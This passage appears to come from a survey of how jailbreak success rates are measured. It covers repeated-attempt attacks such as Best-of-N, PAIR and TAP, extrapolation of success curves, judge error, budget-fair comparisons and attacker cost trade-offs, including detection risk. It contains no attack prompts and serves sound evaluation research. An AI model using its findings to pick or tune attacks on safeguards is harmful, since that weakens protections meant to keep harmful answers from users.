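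An average over single attempts can also hide how many requests are at risk. *Depth, Not Breadth*, the study whose extrapolation failed, compares two defenses on Gemma-2-9B. SAGE, which has the model check each request before answering, stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, and a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. Each of 100 requests was tried 100 times, and at least one attempt succeeded for 12 requests against SAGE and 10 against the classifier. The rates imply roughly 20 successful attempts against SAGE, spread over 12 requests, and roughly 440 against the classifier, concentrated on 10. SAGE's failure rate per attempt was about 20 times lower, but the difference between 12 and 10 requests is too small to rank the defenses.

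If an experimenter stores M attempts at a request, of which c succeeded, there is an exact way to calculate success for any smaller number N. The chance that a random selection of N attempts contains a success is

1 − C(M − c, N) / C(M, N),

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. One success in 100 attempts gives a 10% chance of success within 10.

This works only if the stored attempts differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports that its first experiment did not meet this condition because one attack sent the same prompt every time to a model running at temperature zero, so its hundred attempts were in effect one. The paper recommends checking the number of distinct replies per request, which should be close to the number of attempts unless a defense is returning a standard refusal.

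### Predicting success at larger budgets

Testing thousands of attempts on every request is expensive, so researchers try to predict the rest of the success curve from its beginning. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, ran their attack up to 10,000 times on each of 159 HarmBench requests. It eventually succeeded on 78% of them against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had answered 0.6% when asked once in plain words. Across many models, the curve roughly followed a power law,

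−log(success rate after N attempts) = a × N^(−b),

with a and b fitted separately for each model. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, the researchers predicted the success rate at 10,000 for text and at 7,200 for images and audio. The predictions missed by 4.6 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models that the attack broke most often.

The early part of these curves is probably too high. Each run stops at its first success, and Hughes and colleagues estimate other possible runs by shuffling the order of the attempts. A request that first succeeded on attempt 200 is then given a 50% chance of succeeding within 100. For a request with a true 1% chance of success per attempt, this method gives an average success rate of about 85% at 100 attempts, when the correct figure is 63%. The published 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 100 attempts is probably too high for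 the same reason, but the results at the full 10,000 attempts are not. A curve that starts too high also rises too slowly, which may partly explain why the predictions were too low.

A 2026 method called SABER starts from the differences between requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the requests' chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It follows that the share of requests still unbroken shrinks in proportion to N^(−α) once N is large, where α depends on how many requests have very small chances. To predict success at N attempts from a test with n attempts, SABER uses

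S(N) = 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n / N)^α.

If 30% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, for example, about 12% should remain after 1,000.

The researchers tested SABER on all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points and a largest error of about 6 points. It can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In one case it predicted that 466 attempts would break 95% of requests, and the true number was 484.

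An alternative is to estimate each request's chance of success within k attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is that request's observed success rate. These estimates had an average error of 12.04 points and were nearly always too low. A request with a small chance per attempt may never succeed in the first 100, and this method then estimates its chance as zero for any number of attempts. Using one average p for all requests instead overstates success at large budgets.

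SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 2.3 percentage points, using only 50 attempts per request. Much longer extrapolations are riskier. A beta distribution gives practically every request some chance of success, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100% eventually. That assumption fails for a request the model would never answer. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the power law itself, because its model of the attack doesn't predict a clean one. It attributes the faster rise that others have seen at very large N to the size of the test sets. That is plausible, because after enough attempts only a few of the hardest requests in a list of 159 remain unbroken, and the unbroken share then falls exponentially whatever the curve looked like before.

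### Errors by the judge

Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests 100 times to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, using the original wording and the software's default temperature of 0.8. They graded the replies in several ways.

| Grading method | Requests with at least one success in 100 |
|---|---:|
| No listed refusal phrase in the reply | 100% |
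| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model with a stricter scoring guide | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | about 42% |

When the model answered each request only once, none of the three automatic methods found any successes. But a single refusal is weak evidence of safety, because with repeated attempts the model gave harmful answers to about two-fifths of the requests, even under the strictest grading. Keyword matching probably overstated the number of successes, since more than half of those it counted were likely false. Some of these were incoherent text that contained no refusal.

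False successes accumulate over repeated attempts in the same way as real ones. If a judge wrongly counts a fraction f of harmless replies as successful attacks, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^k. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge with a 1% error rate, which would produce a reported success rate of 39.5% after 50 attempts per request even if the model never gave a harmful answer. After 100 attempts, the rate would be 63%.

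Keeping false successes below 5% at 100 attempts requires a judge with an error rate below about 0.05%. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would require the judge to classify about 6,000 harmless replies without a mistake, far more than researchers usually check. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that misclassifies one reply to a request will tend to misclassify similar ones. This makes the overall rate of false successes lower than the formula suggests, but researchers would have to check the replies to find out how much lower.

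Over repeated attempts, missing a harmful reply distorts the results less than labelling a harmless one harmful. A judge that misses one harmful reply may catch the next, but every extra attempt is another chance to record a false success. Judges that look equally accurate on single replies can therefore give very different results for 100 attempts.

Hughes and colleagues avoided most of this problem by reading every reply that their judge had flagged. This removes false successes from the final count, but when the judge has stopped a run by mistake, the request then counts as a failure even though it had attempts left. They blame such cases for the plateaus in their curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, which they say wrongly suggest a limit on the attack. These runs are censored where they stopped, and it would be better to resume them.

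The standard of harm a judge applies can also matter as much as its errors. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, one attack got past SAGE on 67, 22 and 15 of 100 requests on three models. Counting only replies with specific, usable details reduced these numbers to 24, 8 and 1.

### One success or success every time

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, object to counting one success in many attempts. They argue that lucky draws inflate published success rates, and they count a jailbreak as successful only if all k evaluations agree. For independent evaluations that each succeed with probability p, the two rules give

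- at least one success: 1 − (1 − p)^k
- success every time: p^k.

With p at 50% and k at 10, the first is 99.9% and the second is 0.1%.

They tested four attacks, including Best-of-N, PAIR and TAP, on five models with up to 70 billion parameters. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. But when they set the judge's temperature to zero, the rate did not fall at all. By their own account, the whole decline came from the judge changing its mind. The experiment is good evidence against using a judge that answers at random, but it says little about whether the attacks work reliably. A judge at temperature zero can also make the same mistake ten times in a row, which the stricter rule would count as a consistent success. (The test set had only ten prompts, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.)

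Hughes and colleagues provide better evidence on reliability. They sent each prompt that had worked once another 100 times. At a temperature of 1, the text prompts produced a harmful reply about 30% of the time on average. Under the all-success rule with k = 10, a prompt with that rate would almost never count as a success.

The right rule depends on the attacker. Someone who wants one answer and can recognize it needs only one success, so the relevant figure is the success rate within k attempts. Someone who wants to share a prompt or build it into a program needs one that keeps working, as does someone who can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. For these attackers, the share of repeats that succeed is more useful than a rule requiring every repeat to succeed, because it distinguishes a prompt that works 90% of the time from one that works 10% of the time. With ten repeats,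 the stricter rule would usually reject both.

### Comparing attacks at the same number of attempts

If more attempts always help, a comparison between attacks has to fix the number of attempts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 attacks with the same limit of 100 calls to the target model per request. Each generated reply counts as one call, even if it is a refusal, is blocked or is returned in a batch with others.

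On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of 200 HarmBench requests within 5 calls, and Best-of-N on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, TAP reached 91.5% and Best-of-N 96.0%, a difference of only nine requests. If the two attacks failed on entirely different requests, 17 requests defeated only TAP and 8 defeated only Best-of-N. Two equally strong attacks would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. A cautious reading is that TAP is faster on this model and that Best-of-N catches up by 100 calls.

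Rankings based on averages over five models on JailbreakBench also changed with the number of calls. PAIR was last of eight attacks at 1 call, third at 5 and sixth at 100. Best-of-N and TAP tied at 30 calls, each with a 59.6% success rate.

The study also reports the average number of target calls, a capped mean that counts each failed run as the full 100 calls. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP has a lower average than Best-of-N (16.2 calls against 27.4), although Best-of-N eventually breaks more requests. Some averages in the appendix don't fit this definition. In one test against GPT-4o, TAP has a success rate of 71.0% and an average of 18.1 calls. The average should be at least 29.7, because the 29% of runs that failed contribute 29 calls and the successful runs at least another 0.7. Perhaps some runs stopped early and the average includes only the calls they made. The main HarmBench results do not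 have this problem.

In the experiments by He and colleagues, every target model ran at temperature zero. This probably puts simple repetition at a disadvantage, because a repeated attempt gains almost nothing from the randomness of the model's replies. Hughes and colleagues found that Best-of-N lost between 0.7 and 27.7 percentage points on text models when they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0. Other attacks may lose something too, so it is hard to say how the ranking would change at a higher temperature.

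The reversal Nguyen and colleagues found, mentioned earlier, is larger but harder to interpret. Against Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 replies each, while one called DeepInception succeeded on 32% with a single reply. When both could use at most five replies, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%. But the researchers had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, which gave it fewer starting points. They acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effect of this change from that of the smaller budget.

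#### Repetition as the baseline

A fair test of a jailbreak also compares it with asking the plain question the same number of times. Luo and Han included this baseline for every budget. With 80 attempts against Vicuna, plain requests had a 98% success rate and TAP had 75%. TAP did better than plain requests on better-protected models, with 36% versus 11% on GPT-4o and 17% versus 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.

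*LIAR* (2024) makes a similar criticism of PAIR. In its analysis of attacks on GPT-3.5, most of PAIR's success came from drawing many initial prompts and keeping the best, and relatively little came from the revisions that are meant to be its advantage. The paper presents a rival attack, so this result helps its case. For Best-of-N, altering the request does matter. After 500 attempts, Hughes and colleagues found success rates 3.5 to 22 times those of unaltered requests on three leading models of the time.

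Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions from attack success rates rest either on comparing unlike quantities or on poor measurements. Comparing a success rate within one attempt to a success rate within 100 is an example of the first problem, and using the same budget for both attacks fixes it. Even with equal budgets, the comparison can be wrong if the judge makes more mistakes on one attack's replies than on the other's.

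### Attacks with several variants

Many attacks have adjustable settings, and papers often report results for only the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that papers should report the success rate of every variant tried, along with the mean and the union, which is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeded. Their tests of PAIR on Mistral-7B make a strong case for this. Across three prompt templates and one to three rounds of revision, the best combination succeeded on 69% of requests, but the mean over all nine was 39.7%, so someone who picked a combination at random would, on average, have done much worse.

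With three rounds of revision, 88% of requests were broken by at least one of the three templates (the union), 19 points more than by the best single template. Maple and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that different templates break different requests. But an attacker who tries all three templates makes up to nine calls per request instead of three, so the extra attempts may explain part of the gap.

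With one round, the three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests on Mistral-7B. If their successes were statistically independent, at least one template would succeed on 1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76, or 49%, of requests. The actual figure was 48%. On Qwen3-0.6B, the same calculation gives 68%, and the actual figure was 66%. The templates therefore show no sign of succeeding on different requests more often than chance would produce. Using all three might still beat three attempts with the best one, since repeats of one template are more likely to fail on the same requests, but the experiment would have to include those repeats to show it.

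The gap in budgets is wider for bijection learning, the other attack in the study. The best of its 36 variants broke 81% of requests on Mistral-7B with one call per request, and all 36 together broke 100% with 36 calls per request. For such cases, Luo and Han sensibly fix the total number of calls per request and divide it among an attack's variants, so an attack with more variants gets fewer repeats of each.

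### Discounting late successes

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a single score that combines success with cost. Their measure, ASR-STEP, gives a failed request zero and a successful one

1 − 0.2 × (K / N)²,

where K is the number of calls after the first and N is the most the experiment allows. The score for an attack is the average over all requests. A success on the first call counts as 1, and one on the last possible call counts as 0.8.

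They tested three attacks on three small models. The results for PAIR, which had a limit of 20 iterations, are these:

| Model | Plain success rate | ASR-STEP | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna-7B | 17% | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 31% | 24.8% | 0.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | 60% | 48.0% | 0.8 |

A ratio of exactly 0.8 is possible only if every success received the maximum penalty. The paper says that PAIR used all 20 iterations in these experiments, which may be why. The discounted score is therefore the plain rate multiplied by a constant, and it doesn't show which successes came early. Menon and Cheng suggest that PAIR's discount is larger than that of GCG, a white-box attack in the same table, because each PAIR iteration has a higher cost, but the formula has no term for the cost of an iteration. GCG lost only 15% to 16% of its success rate over up to 250 steps, while PAIR lost 20% over 20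 iterations.

The formula would have weaknesses even with accurate counts. A success that uses half the allowed calls loses only 5% of its value. Because K is divided by N, raising the limit also raises the score for the same success. A success after 19 extra calls scores 0.8 when the maximum is 19, but 0.99 when it is 99. The penalty also never exceeds 20%, so an attack that breaks 60% of requests using every allowed call scores 48%, more than one that breaks 47% on the first call. Some readers might accept that ranking, but it depends on the value 0.2, and the paper gives no reason for choosing it.

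The third attack, PAP, makes a single call, so its score equals its plain success rate. On two models the rates are 16.16% and 60.82%, which are impossible with 100 requests but match 16 successes out of 99 and 59 out of 97. According to a footnote, the researchers excluded requests for which the attack repeatedly failed to produce a prompt. Counting those requests as failures, as an attacker would, gives rates of 16% and 59%. On Zephyr-7B, this moves PAP from ahead of PAIR's 60% to behind it, although a difference of one request is too small to show which attack is better.

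### Costs that target calls leave out

An attack may call the attacker's own model as well as the target. ReNeLLM, the strongest existing attack in the study by He and colleagues, succeeded on 98.7% of requests with an average of 3.9 target calls, but it also makes many calls to the attacker's model to rewrite each prompt repeatedly before sending it. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed one target call to break 60% of requests, at an average of 17.5 attacker calls. PAIR needed 13 target calls but only 7.1 attacker calls. An attacker worried about detection would prefer ReNeLLM, while one with a free account and little computing power might prefer PAIR.

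*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares attacks on one scale by counting the arithmetic operations each uses, and plots success against that total instead of against calls. Larger models take much more computation to break with attacks that calculate gradients, but hardly more with templates that need little computation. Within a single model, the computation needed can differ by a factor of about five between categories of harm. A count of target calls would not show the first finding, since one call to a large model takes far more computation than one call to a small model.

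He and colleagues object that outsiders can't know how many operations a commercial model uses per reply, and that two attacks with equal computation may differ greatly in how much they risk detection. Both points are fair for attacks on commercial services. For open models that attackers can run on their own machines, nobody else monitors the calls, and computation is the better measure. He and colleagues instead limit target calls and report attacker calls separately. These counts still leave out the length of the prompts and replies, the price per call and the work of writing templates by hand.
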